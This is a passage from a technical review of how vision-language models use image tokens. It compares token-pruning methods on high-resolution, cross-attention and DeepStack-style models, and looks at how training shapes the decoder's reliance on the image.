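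Tiling also represents every object twice, once in the overview and once in a crop. A method that removes similar tokens may treat the two versions as duplicates, although they serve different purposes. LLaVA-NeXT-7B did better on ScienceQA and MMBench with only the overview, and better on TextVQA and POPE with only the crops. In InternVL3.5-8B, the overview has 16% of the image tokens but receives 36% of the text's attention to the image. Jiang and colleagues therefore reserved up to 128 tokens for the overview in every method they tested on that model.

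### Methods that divide the budget

HiRED starts from a fixed total number of tokens and divides it in three steps:

1. The overview gets half of the total.
2. The crops share the other half. Each crop's share depends on how much attention the encoder's summary token gives to the corresponding region of the overview in the first layer.
3. Within the overview and each crop, HiRED keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the summary token near the end of the encoder.

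When LLaVA-NeXT keeps 576 image tokens in total, 288 come from the overview. The crops share the other 288 in proportion to the attention their regions receive, so a crop with 40% of the attention keeps 115 and one with 10% keeps 28. In an ablation by Arif and colleagues, dividing the total equally among the overview and the crops lowered the DocVQA score from 59.2 to 48.8.

The next table gives their main results for LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

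| Benchmark | All tokens | 40% kept | 20% kept | Relative score at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 73.2 | 73.8 | 73.4 | 100% |
| POPE | 87.6 | 88.2 | 87.0 | 99% |
| VQAv2 | 80.3 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 97% |
| TextVQA | 64.8 | 63.6 | 61.4 | 95% |
| OCRBench (of 1,000) | 501 | 488 | 475 | 95% |
| DocVQA | 73.4 | 68.7 | 60.8 | 83% |
| ChartQA | 54.8 | 46.5 | 42.0 | 77% |

GlobalCom², the method that Liu and colleagues propose, also uses the overview to set the crops' budgets, but it prunes the overview at the overall ratio. If R is the share of tokens to keep and n the number of crops, crop j keeps the share

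rⱼ = R × (1 + σⱼ − 1/n)

where the weights σⱼ sum to 1 and grow with the attention that each crop's region receives in the overview. Within a crop, the method ranks each token by the average of two scores: its attention in the crop and the attention at the same place in the overview.

As printed, the formula can barely change the budgets. The regions' attention scores sum to 1, and the method divides the differences between them by 10 before a softmax turns them into weights. Even if one of four crops received all the attention, it would keep only about 2% more tokens than with equal budgets. Yet Liu and colleagues report that uneven budgets raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's relative score from 94.2% to 95.6% with a quarter of the tokens, so their software may scale the scores differently. Adding the overview's scores to the ranking raised the relative score to 96.7%.

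Across eight benchmarks, GlobalCom² kept 98.5%, 96.7% and 91.6% of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's performance with 50%, 25% and 10% of the tokens. FastV kept 95.5%, 93.4% and 85.4%. With 10% of the tokens, GlobalCom² also kept 90.5% of the performance of LLaVA-OneVision, a later tiling model. The LLaVA-NeXT benchmarks include TextVQA but not DocVQA or ChartQA, the two on which HiRED lost the most.

### Twenty-five per cent of what?

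*EntropyPrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested FastV on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model's average score across MMBench in English and Chinese, MMStar, MMMU and AI2D fell from 71.2 to 63.8 with 25% of the tokens kept, and to 49.8 with 12.5% kept. Other studies of the same method and model report very different losses.

| Study | Image tokens before pruning | Kept | Average relative score | English MMBench |
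|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 576 | 128 (22%) | 91% | 88.7 → 84.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Not fixed | 25% | 90% | 79.8 → 77.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Not fixed | 12.5% | 70% | 79.8 → 53.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1,296 | About 256 (20%) | 87% | 83.1 → 77.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1,296 | 128 (10%) | 52% | 83.1 → 41.3 |

With 128 tokens, FastV kept 91% of the performance in one study and 52% in another. The studies used different sets of benchmarks, but both included MMBench, where the results differed in the same way.

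Part of the explanation is how Jiang and colleagues count tokens. They match methods by the average number of image tokens per decoder layer:

average = (k₁ + k₂ + … + k_L) / L

Here kₗ is the number of image tokens entering layer l, and L is the number of layers. FastV processes all 1,296 tokens in the layers before it prunes. If it prunes after layer 2 of 28, it can keep only about 38 tokens in the remaining layers to average 128 overall, whereas a method that prunes before the decoder can keep 128 throughout. Averaging allows a fair comparison of compute. But when it is used to measure how many tokens the model needs, it makes FastV look worse than it would if it kept 128 tokens after pruning.

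The number of tokens before pruning also depends on how researchers prepare the images. For general and text-reading questions, Jiang and colleagues resized every image to 1,008 by 1,008 pixels for Qwen2.5-VL. A photo of 504 by 504 pixels would normally produce 324 tokens, but enlarging it to that size produces 1,296 without adding any detail. Deleting 75% of those tokens would still leave 324, so some of the redundancy in such a test comes from the enlargement.

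Ratios are even harder to compare across models. The RefCOCO photos are typically about 640 by 480 pixels, and Qwen2.5-VL processes them at their original size in the localization tests. The token counts in the table are estimates for a photo of this size and assume that InternVL3.5 uses all six tiles. The table also includes the localization results for CAR, Jiang and colleagues' method.

| Model | Tokens before pruning | Share kept | Tokens kept | Relative localization score |
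|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 576 | 11.1% | 64 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | About 391 | 9.9% | About 39 | 78% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | About 1,792 | 9.9% | About 177 | 85% |

InternVL3.5 keeps over four times as many tokens as Qwen2.5-VL at the same ratio, so its smaller loss doesn't show that its image tokens are more redundant. Although people usually call Qwen2.5-VL a high-resolution model, it uses fewer tokens than LLaVA-1.5 for these photos. It also keeps more of its score than LLaVA-1.5 does, even with fewer tokens left.

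*Balanced Token Pruning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives token counts for models with a fixed resolution and ratios for those with dynamic resolution. It reports that its method keeps 96.7% of performance on average while removing 78% of the tokens. Among the models tested, the remaining 22% is about 127 tokens in LLaVA-1.5 but up to 634 in LLaVA-NeXT, so an average over such models can't show how many tokens an image requires.

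### General questions, documents and localization

Looking at each task separately avoids some of these problems, because each model can then be compared with itself. The next table gives CAR's relative scores with 9.9% or 11.1% of the image tokens kept.

| Model | MMBench | TextVQA | OCRBench | ChartQA | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98% | 93% | 84% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92% | 86% | 65% | 56% | 55% |
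| InternVL3.5-8B | 94% | 86% | 79% | 80% | 85% |

All three models lose least on MMBench's general questions, though guessing makes losses on multiple-choice questions look smaller. They lose more on charts and text reading. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because Jiang and colleagues enlarged many images for Qwen2.5-VL but kept them at their original size for Qwen3-VL, and InternVL3.5's tile limit varied by benchmark.

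Localization can deteriorate quickly when tokens are removed from Qwen3-VL-8B. CAR kept 84.9% of the score with 25% of the tokens, but 54.7% with 9.9%. Nüwa, the next-best method at the lower ratio, kept 34.0%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 25% of the tokens, CAR kept 92.7%, random pruning 63.4%, and FastV 31.2%.

Performance on documents and charts can also drop suddenly as more tokens are pruned. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 87.1 on ChartQA before pruning, 76.1 with 128 of 1,296 image tokens, and 37.5 with 32. Its MMBench score fell much less, from 83.1 before pruning to 76.5 with 32 tokens.

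### More redundancy, or more use of detail?

These results could mean that high-resolution input contains more redundancy, so pruning can remove more of it, or that newer models use the extra detail and therefore tolerate less pruning. HiRED's DocVQA results support parts of both readings. LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 60.8 with a fifth of its tokens (576), while LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 28.1 with all 576 of its own. Better training data may explain some of that gap. Removing the other four-fifths of LLaVA-NeXT's tokens lowered its score by 12.6 points, so they were not entirely redundant.

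The case for redundancy is stronger on general questions. *How Many Visual Tokens Do Multimodal Language Models Need?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 235 billion parameters on 11 benchmarks, none of them dedicated to documents, charts or localization. Its pruning method, F³A, needed 39.9% of the image tokens on average to retain 97% of full performance, while the best competing method needed 50.1%. The largest model needed 41.2%, so larger models didn't need a noticeably smaller share.

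Even 39.9% may be too high. In Qwen3-VL-2B, F³A lowered the ScienceQA score from 86.3 to 73.5 when it kept 60% of the tokens, and to 73.1 when it kept 20%. If the first cut had removed essential image content, the second should have lowered the score much further. The initial drop more likely comes from a difference between the pruned and unpruned set-ups. With 40% of the tokens kept, leaving out ScienceQA raises the model's average relative score from 96.6% to 98.2%.

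The extra tokens are mostly redundant when the question concerns the general content of a diagram, but much less so when the answer is printed in small letters. Wang and colleagues compared six methods of cutting LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 2,880 image tokens to 320. The best score with 320 tokens was 62.5 on AI2D, compared with 65.6 with all 2,880, and 33.1 on OCRBench, compared with 43.7.

The localization losses don't fit either reading well, because the photos are small and part of the loss comes from how attention is normalized. When pruning deletes image tokens, the text tokens keep their unnormalized attention weights, so the image's total share of attention falls. CAR compensates by adding log(N/k) to the attention scores of the remaining image tokens, where N is the original number of image tokens and k is the number kept. This multiplies their unnormalized weights by N/k, or about 10 when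 a tenth of the tokens remain.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the same 9.9% of tokens, this correction raised the average localization score from 26.8 to 66.8, compared with 85.5 before pruning. Most of the apparent loss of detail therefore came from reduced attention to tokens that remained after pruning. This explanation does not hold for the other two families. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which receives further image features in its first three decoder layers, the correction added 2.1 points with one method of choosing tokens and removed 1.6 points with random pruning. In InternVL3.5-8B, it lowered the localization score from 76.2 to 66.4 because it gave too much extra weight to the overview. Correcting the overview and the tiles separately brought the score back to 75.8, which was no better than making no correction.

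## Models that supply the image at several decoder layers

LLaVA-1.5's decoder receives all its image tokens at the input, so text tokens that take up image information at layer 10 must get it from those tokens. Some other models supply image features at several decoder layers. For these models, saying that text takes up the image "in the early layers" is incomplete, because it doesn't specify which features have entered by then.

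Two designs work this way: cross-attention models, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, and DeepStack-style models, such as Qwen3-VL.

### Reading the image from outside the sequence

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, started with a finished language model, kept its weights fixed and inserted new cross-attention layers between the existing ones. A resampler first condensed each image into 64 vectors. In an inserted layer, each text token forms a query from its vector hᵢ, and each image vector vⱼ provides a key and a value. Adapting the notation of Vo, the layer updates the text token to

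hᵢ + tanh(g) · Σⱼ βᵢⱼ W_V vⱼ

Here W_V vⱼ is the value of image vector j, and the layer computes the weights βᵢⱼ from queries and keys as in ordinary attention. The gate g is a single learned number for each layer. It starts at zero, so a new layer changes nothing at first, and training then determines how much image information the layer adds. A gated feed-forward network follows each of these attention steps.

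Llama 3.2 Vision has far more image vectors, up to about 6,400 per image. According to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, these vectors combine features from several layers of the vision encoder. The Hugging Face configuration files for the 11B and 90B versions list the positions of the cross-attention layers. The numbering starts at 0 and includes the inserted layers.

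| Model | Layers in total | Cross-attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 40 | 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33, 38 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 100 | 3, 8, 13 and every fifth layer after that, up to 98 |

These layers all read the same image vectors, each with its own matrices, and no decoder layer updates those vectors. The image is therefore frozen throughout the decoder, whereas the experiments on LLaVA-1.5 stopped updating image tokens partway through the model. Each newly generated token reads the image again at all 8 or 20 of these layers.

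### The four claims in a cross-attention model

- The attention claim has no direct equivalent. The weights βᵢⱼ cover only image vectors, so the image gets all the attention in a cross-attention layer and none in the others, and the system prompt cannot compete with it. A comparable measure would be how much each cross-attention layer changes the text vectors.
- The removal claim still makes sense. Software can let the first cross-attention layer read every image vector and give the later ones only a selection.
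- The withdrawal claim becomes a claim about skipping all cross-attention layers beyond a certain depth.
- The first half of the transfer claim is true by design, because the text tokens are the only vectors in the decoder's sequence and must carry whatever the model uses from the image. The open question is whether they take it up early.

### Trimming features after the first reading

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*, tested the removal claim with a method called Trimmed Llama, which needs no training:

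1. At the first cross-attention layer, add up the attention that each image vector receives from all text tokens, separately for each head.
2. For each head, select the highest-ranked share of the image vectors, such as 20%.
3. Keep every vector that at least one head selected, and give only these to the later cross-attention layers.

The number of vectors kept depends on how much the heads' selections overlap. In the 90B model, each of the 64 heads selected 15% of the vectors. If the selections had been independent, almost all the vectors would have been kept, but only about half were, so the heads tend to select the same vectors.

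The table shows results for the 11B model. MMVP tests models on pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically. The share of vectors left varies by benchmark, so the first column gives a range.

| Image vectors left | SEED-Bench | MME | MMVP | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.6 | 1,686 | 46.7 | 88.3 |
| 47–62%, Trimmed Llama | 72.1 | 1,683 | 47.3 | 87.3 |
| 27–35%, Trimmed Llama | 69.8 | 1,676 | 39.3 | 84.9 |
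| 14–21%, Trimmed Llama | 62.3 | 1,586 | 33.0 | 83.5 |
| 50%, every second vector | 71.8 | 1,628 | 46.0 | 85.9 |
| 50%, random | 67.0 | 1,537 | 44.7 | 83.2 |

Removing about half of the vectors lowers scores very little, and the 90B model did equally well. The removal claim therefore holds for this design at a moderate ratio, at least on general questions. None of the four benchmarks focuses on documents, charts or localization, where pruning hurts performance most in other models.

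Selecting vectors by attention also beats random selection more clearly here than in LLaVA-1.5 at the same ratio. But on SEED-Bench, taking every second vector works almost as well as attention and much better than random selection. Taking every second vector and selecting at random both cover the image fairly evenly at 50%, so coverage alone is unlikely to explain the gap between them. Random selection might do worse because it sometimes removes a few vectors that the text always attends to. In an example from Lee and colleagues, nearly every text token attended to certain vectors at every cross-attention layer.

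This result is weak evidence about which layers need the image. Lee and colleagues always removed image vectors after the first cross-attention layer, and the later layers could still attend to the remaining half. The model might have extracted all the useful image information at layer 3, or it might have kept using the remaining vectors up to layer 38. The similar attention patterns across layers don't distinguish between these possibilities either, because two layers can attend to the same vector and extract different information from it.

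The practical gain depends on how many requests the model handles at once. With about half of the vectors left, the time to the first answer token fell by 4% for a single request and by 20% for 32 simultaneous requests.

### Switching cross-attention layers off

A better test of depth is to disable some of the cross-attention layers. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) did this in the 90B model, keeping only the cross-attention layers in a middle range, then only those outside it. The table gives relative scores, and the counts assume that the paper numbers layers as the configuration file does.

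| Active cross-attention layers | Number active | Multiple choice | Open questions | CV-Bench (spatial) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within layers 10–65 | 11 | 108.5% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 103.5% |
| Outside layers 10–65 | 9 | 34.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% | 39.5% |
| Within layers 15–65 | 10 | 104.1% | 94.3% | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Outside layers 15–65 | 10 | 38.4% | 48.0% | 50.1% | 44.6% |

The last two rows each cover ten layers. The middle ten preserve nearly the whole score, while the other ten preserve less than half. Even that lower score may not depend on the image, since InternVL2-8B, which Palacios and colleagues also tested, keeps about 47% of its score on the same seven benchmarks when it gets no image.

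This contradicts the idea that the decoder reads the image in its first few layers. The 90B model can skip the cross-attention layers at 3, 8 and 13 with almost no loss, and most of the image information it needs comes from layers 18 to 63 (roughly 18 to 64% of its depth). That is close to the range in which LLaVA-1.5's text tokens take up image information. The text also carries this information through the last 36 layers without attending to the image again, so a form of the withdrawal claim holds too.

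Disabling a cross-attention layer has fewer side effects than blocking attention in LLaVA-1.5. It leaves the attention among text tokens unchanged, so no attention sink disappears. Meta also never trained the language model's own weights on images, so its original layers already worked without cross-attention. But the later cross-attention layers learned to work with text vectors that the earlier ones had modified.

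The scores above 100% all come from multiple-choice tests and may partly reflect how the answers were formatted. With all its layers active, Llama scored 0 on POPE and 25.7 on ChartQA, where InternVL2-8B scored 85.7 and 82.6. Llama's answers were probably often in a format that the scoring software didn't accept, and disabling layers could change that format. None of the seven benchmarks is a dedicated test of reading text, which in other families needs image tokens until the latest layers.

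The two studies suggest that a layer can rank image vectors well without contributing much to the answer. Trimmed Llama selects vectors by their attention at layer 3, a layer the 90B model hardly needs. This can work if later layers attend to the same vectors, as Lee and colleagues observed. But in LLaVA-1.5, attention after two layers poorly predicts which tokens matter later.

### Adding features to tokens already in the decoder

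DeepStack takes a different approach, which Meng, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepStack*. Their model first gives the decoder 576 image tokens from a 336-pixel version of the picture, like LLaVA-1.5. It also encodes a 672-pixel version in crops, joins the results into one large grid of 2,304 vectors and divides them into four sets of 576. Each set contains one high-resolution neighbour for every original image token. The decoder adds these sets to the image tokens, one layer at a time:

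H₁ = L₁(X) + S₁, H₂ = L₂(H₁) + S₂, and so on up to S₄

Here X stands for the original image tokens, Lₖ for the processing in decoder layer k, and Sₖ for the set added after that layer. The model uses 2,880 image vectors, but they occupy only 576 positions in the sequence.

In tests with the language model Phi-3, supplying extra image detail at several decoder layers raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 49.1 to 51.1, and the DocVQA score from 31.7 to 38.7. Adding the original tokens again instead of new ones left the average at 49.1, so the gain comes from the extra detail. The detail also has to match the place it describes, since the average was only 49.0 when each layer received a whole crop instead of matching neighbours.

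Meng and colleagues also varied the layer at which the image first enters. Performance changed little when the image entered before layer 8 of 32 but dropped sharply when it entered after the midpoint. A decoder trained this way can therefore work without image information in its first few layers, which is further evidence that those layers aren't essential for processing the image.

Qwen3-VL and IBM's Granite Vision use variants of this idea. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues compare them with the original, and call the features at the decoder's input the main entry and those added at deeper layers the later entries.

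| | Original DeepStack (7B) | Qwen3-VL-8B | Granite Vision 4.1-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main entry | Low-resolution view | Final encoder features | Final encoder features |
| Later entries | Four sets from a high-resolution version | Three sets from intermediate encoder layers | Three sets from intermediate encoder layers, then four from the final one |
| Where they enter | After each of the first four decoder layers | After each of the first three decoder layers | Decoder layers 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21 |
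| Higher resolution than main entry | Yes | No | No |

FastV usually deletes tokens after layer 2, when each model has received a different share of its image input. By then, Qwen3-VL has received two of its three later sets of image features, the original DeepStack two of four, and Granite none of seven. Software that deletes an image token at this point must also discard the features that the model would have added to it. Deleting one token from the original DeepStack removes five vectors' worth of image content, so a pruning ratio based on sequence length does not show how much detail is lost.

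In Qwen3-VL, all the image content is in place after the third layer. From then on, the removal, withdrawal and transfer claims mean the same as they do for LLaVA-1.5. This early placement also weakens the explanation in *Where Vision Becomes Text* for why Qwen3-VL-4B is most sensitive to interventions on text reading at layers 16 to 20. The added features arrive more than ten layers earlier, so their timing doesn't explain the late sensitivity.

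The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* compares two versions of an internal 15-billion-parameter model, one with DeepStack and one without. DeepStack raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 74.7 to 76.0 and the DocVQA score from 89.5 to 91.1. The comparison shows that training with the later entries helps, but it doesn't show what the finished model uses them for, since an answer such as "red" could come from either the first entry or a later one if both show the same red bus.

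### Two versions of one photograph

To separate the entries, Du and colleagues gave them different versions of the same image. They chose 64 photographs with two suitable objects each and recoloured one object at a time, which made 128 pairs of images that differed only in whether that object was red or blue. The test had three steps:

1. Give one entry the features of the red object and the other entry the unedited photograph. Ask what colour the object is.
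2. Replace the red object's features with those of the blue one, at the same entry only, and ask again.
3. Ask about the second, unchanged object in both cases, as a control.

If the answer about the recoloured object turns blue, the edited entry decided it. The table counts these changes.

| Model | Only main entry edited | Only later entries edited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81 of 124 (65%) | 0 of 124 |
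| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93 of 126 (74%) | 0 of 126 |
| Granite Vision 4.1-4B | 24 of 128 (19%) | 34 of 128 (27%) |
| Original DeepStack (7B) | 6 of 128 (5%) | 80 of 128 (63%) |

The answer follows the main entry in the Qwen models and the later entries in the original DeepStack. Granite's answers also tend to follow the later entries, but only weakly. No more than four control answers changed in any test, so the edits didn't simply make the models answer "blue" more often.

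These percentages understate the main entry's influence in Qwen3-VL because they include answers that weren't "red" before the edit. Of the answers that were "red", editing the main entry changed 85% in the 8B model and 87% in the 32B model. In the original DeepStack, editing the later entries changed 75%.

The entries could also differ because one edit is larger, so Du and colleagues rescaled the edits to the same size relative to the vectors they were added to. They measured size in two ways and also varied the answer format. The preferred entry did not change in either Qwen model or in the original DeepStack. Granite's preference reversed under some of these settings, so its result is less certain.

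Du and colleagues tested nine models, seven of which share one design and lineage. Five of these are Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two are Cosmos3 models, which NVIDIA made by training Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B further. All seven favour the main entry, which shows that the pattern holds across model sizes and after some additional training. But the study covers only three implementations, and two of them are represented by a single model each.

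The three models also differ in encoder features, connectors, resolution, insertion depth and training. The original DeepStack's later entries might dominate because they contain four times as many vectors as its main entry, at a higher resolution. The study can't separate this effect from those of the other differences.

### When the main image is degraded

Qwen3-VL's later entries never changed an answer about a photograph, but editing them made "blue" slightly more likely. Their influence can grow when the main entry gives weaker evidence.

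Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-32B whether the stripes on a shape were vertical or horizontal, while the features supplied at later layers conflicted with the main image. The same later features switched 20% of the answers when the main image was sharp and 81% when it was slightly blurred. When the later features didn't conflict with the main image, the model answered every question correctly with either version, so accuracy alone would not have shown the effect of blurring.

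Degrading the main image strengthened the later entries' effect on answer probabilities for the colours of drawn shapes in all four models given this test. But it didn't always do so. For example, the strongest blur weakened the later entries' effect on answers about stripes in Qwen3-VL-8B.

Winning a conflict and correcting an error are different abilities, so Du and colleagues ran a recovery test without any conflict. Each entry received either a clear or a degraded version of the same picture, which gives four combinations. If A(main, later) is the accuracy for a combination, the recovery due to the later entries is

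A(degraded, clear) − A(degraded, degraded)

At the strongest stripe blur, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B each lost 50 percentage points when both entries were degraded. Keeping the later features clear restored 48 points in the 32B model but only 8 in the 8B model. The two models have the same interface and both follow the main entry when the entries conflict, so neither property predicts whether the later entries can compensate for a poor main image.

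Recovery also depends on the task. Qwen3-VL-32B recovered none of its loss when it had to read short words. On DocVQA, shrinking pages to 180 pixels on their longer side lowered the 8B and 32B models' scores by 52 and 46 points, and supplying clear features at the later layers restored at most 3 points in either model. The finished models thus seem to read documents almost entirely through the main entry. This is compatible with DeepStack's 1.6-point improvement on DocVQA in the Qwen team's training comparison, because a test on 192 documents might easily miss an effect that small.

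On questions about the attributes of objects in GQA photographs, the original DeepStack could use the image from either entry. Degrading the image at both entries lowered its score by 29 points, but degrading it at only one lowered the score by at most 4. Granite depended more on its later entries. Degrading the image at those alone lowered its score by 20 points, compared with 27 when it was degraded at every entry. These losses are surprisingly small, given that the degraded photographs were only 5 pixels on their longer side. The models must have answered many questions from general knowledge or a rough impression of colour.

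### Deleting one entry

Du and colleagues then removed the image information from one entry at a time by replacing its features with either zeros or the average features of 48 other images. The table gives accuracy on attribute questions about 1,000 new GQA photographs (999 for Granite).

| Main entry | Later entries | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Granite | Original DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
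| Image | Image | 72.5 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 79.5 |
| Image | Zeros | 72.2 | 71.9 | 51.6 | 77.9 |
| Image | Average | 72.0 | 72.7 | 58.8 | 75.7 |
| Zeros | Image | 54.5 | 67.6 | 11.7 | 76.1 |
| Average | Image | 50.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 29.4 |
| Zeros | Zeros | 31.6 | 43.2 | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| Average | Average | 43.1 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 10.4 |

The entries that determine the outcome of a conflict are not necessarily the ones the model needs. In the original DeepStack, the later entries determine the outcome of most conflicts, yet zeroing them lowers the score by less than 2 points. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the later entries do not determine the outcome of any conflict, but when they alone carry the image, they preserve at least three-quarters of what the image adds to the score.

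A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the later entries add 4 points of evidence for whatever colour they contain, and the main entry adds 1. If the later entries contain blue and the main entry red, blue wins by 3 points. Normally both contain red, and red has 5 points. Without the later entries, red still has 1 point and no competitor, so the answer remains correct. The conflict test compares the strength of two signals, whereas deletion tests whether the remaining signal is strong enough on its own. (In the real models, the contributions don't simply add up, as the stripe test showed.)

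The recovery test better predicted the effects of deletion. Before scoring the new photographs, Du and colleagues predicted that Qwen3-VL-8B could work with only its main entry, Granite with only its later entries, and the other two models with either one. Five of these six predictions held when they replaced the deleted entries with zeros, though the standard was lenient. For Qwen3-VL-32B and the original DeepStack, a prediction counted as correct if deletion lowered the score by no more than half the gap between the full score and the score with both entries zeroed.

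The prediction for Granite failed when zeros replaced the image at the main entry, where accuracy was 11.7, but with average features accuracy was 69.8. The original DeepStack shows the opposite pattern, with 76.1 for zeros and 29.4 for average features. Lost image information can't explain such large differences, since neither replacement contains anything about the photograph. One of the two must be disrupting the decoder in some other way, much as blocking attention does in LLaVA-1.5. A deletion test that uses only one kind of replacement could therefore make a dispensable entry look essential.

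How much an entry matters also varies by task. In exploratory runs, dropping the original DeepStack's later entries lowered scores by 3.9 points on GQA's spatial questions and 9.5 on DocVQA. The larger drop on DocVQA makes sense because those entries contain the high-resolution version of the page, which the model needs to read small print.

Unlike pruning tokens, deleting an entry does not reduce the number of image tokens the decoder processes, because the later features share places in the sequence with the main ones. It does reduce the amount of data sent when one machine encodes the image and another runs the decoder. For the original DeepStack, sending only the main entry took 255 kilobytes per image instead of 503. GQA attribute accuracy was 77.5 with the main entry alone, compared with 76.4 for a more heavily compressed version of all entries.

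## Training as an explanation for the differences

Newer models depend on their image tokens in later decoder layers than LLaVA-1.5 does. Training could help explain this, as could connectors, image resolution and the layers at which image features enter. A decoder trained on a modest number of everyday photographs may learn to extract the gist of an image by the middle layers and make little use of the image tokens after that. Training on millions of documents may instead teach it to read individual digits from those tokens in its last layers. If so, a model built exactly like LLaVA-1.5 but trained like a Qwen model would also have a late information horizon.

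### Two training histories

LLaVA-1.5's two training stages used about 1.2 million examples in total. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (Lee and Hwang, 2026) reports that about 40,000 of the instruction examples had no image and that the rest contained 58.6 million answer tokens. The Qwen team trained Qwen2-VL, the predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Krojer and colleagues note that this training had several stages, some with the vision encoder and language model unfrozen.

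LLaVA-1.5's 1.2 million examples with images come to about 0.7 billion tokens at 576 image tokens each, plus a smaller amount of text. If the Qwen team's total also includes image tokens, Qwen2-VL's training was probably more than a thousand times as large. These figures exclude the training that the encoders and language models received before they were combined.

The two models also differ in almost everything else.

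| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | CLIP, frozen | A different encoder, trained in some stages |
| Decoder | Vicuna, 32 layers | Qwen2, 28 layers |
| Connector | One token per patch | One token per 2 × 2 patches |
| Resolution | Fixed, 336 × 336 pixels | Dynamic |
| Position numbers per image token | One | Three (time, height, width) |

Some of these differences also affect what training can achieve. For example, a model learns little about small print from scanned pages if its software shrinks every page to 336 pixels.

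Krojer and colleagues found one sign that training the decoder on images changes how it processes them. In the models they trained with a frozen decoder, the cosine similarity between an image token's vector and its input version often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. In Qwen2-VL-7B, it fell from 0.96 to 0.10 over the decoder. However, a component added equally to all image tokens would also lower the similarity, even if the decoder did no new processing of the image's content. Whether the decoder was frozen also doesn't distinguish the two models in the table, since LLaVA-1.5's decoder was trained on images too.

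### Same architecture, different training

Krojer and colleagues also varied the training of a single architecture, the language model OLMo-7B with CLIP's encoder. They called an image token interpretable if GPT-5 judged that at least one of the five word vectors closest to it related to the picture. In the original set-up, which trained only the connector, using long captions, 72.3% of the image tokens were interpretable.

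| Change to the training set-up | Change in interpretable tokens (points) | Closest words shared with the original (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | +0.4 | 2.5 |
| Simpler connector (one matrix) | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | −2.5 | 1.8 |
| Decoder trained as well | +5.5 | 1.9 |
| Answering only "top" or "bottom" | −34.2 | 0.0 |
| Answering only "top" or "bottom", decoder trained as well | −30.2 | 0.0 |

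Caption length has little effect on the image tokens, but the training task has a large one. A model trained only to say whether an object is in the top or bottom half of a picture develops image tokens that bear no resemblance to the captioning model's. This is the closest any study here comes to isolating the effect of training, but it measures how much image tokens resemble words, not how many layers the model needs them for.

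Lee and Hwang changed the training of LLaVA-1.5 itself. They define the visual information gain of an example as

VIG = L(answer | question, blurred image) − L(answer | question, image)

where L is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, and p is the probability the model gives to each correct token. A positive value means that the image helped. The same difference can be computed for a single word. In LLaVA-1.5's training data, "white" had a gain of 3.59 in one case, which means that the clear image made the word about 36 times as probable (e^3.59). The gain for "of" was 0.01.

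They kept the 70% of image examples with the highest gain and, within those, trained only on the answer tokens whose own gain reached the same threshold. This reduced the answer tokens used in training from 58.6 million to 38.5 million. The retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B gave image tokens a larger share of its attention than the original, especially in the middle layers. Its score on the conversational test MM-Vet rose from 28.6 to 32.7, and the share of captions with an invented object fell from 52.9% to 47.0%.

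How much attention image tokens receive therefore depends partly on training, even when the architecture stays the same and all the examples come from the same collection. An attempt to replicate the attention claim on a new model can fail for that reason alone. But a model that attends more to the image doesn't necessarily need its image tokens for more layers.

It is also unclear which part of the selection caused the change. When Lee and Hwang selected examples but still trained on every word, the MMBench score was 57.6, compared with 65.5 for the original model and 66.3 when they selected both examples and words. Training on visual words may matter more than the choice of examples. The selection raised the share of text-reading examples, keeping 98% of those from OCR-VQA and only 44% of the examples from GQA, but LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on DocVQA, which tests document reading, rose by just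 0.2 points.

### Task complexity and the spread of image information

Harder visual tasks might lead a model to distribute image information differently over its tokens. Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Beyond Redundancy*, studied this in Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo, an open model that places image tokens before the text, as LLaVA does. They generated 8,220 pictures of 1 to 200 simple shapes, varying the shapes, colours and sizes, and also used photographs from COCO. They took four kinds of measurement:

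- Concentration measures describe how unevenly the lengths of the image vectors are distributed. One of them, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if all vectors are equally long and approaches 1 if a single vector accounts for nearly all the length.
- Rank measures estimate how many directions the vectors use. The stable rank is Σσᵢ² / σ₁², where the σᵢ are the singular values of the table of image vectors and σ₁ is the largest. It is 1 if all vectors are identical, and 1.5 if the singular values are 10, 5 and 5.
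- Probes are small networks trained to predict a property of the picture, such as the number of objects, from the vector at one position and layer.
- Deletion tests remove a random share of the image tokens before the decoder (or, in Llama, before the text can read them) and measure the model's answers.

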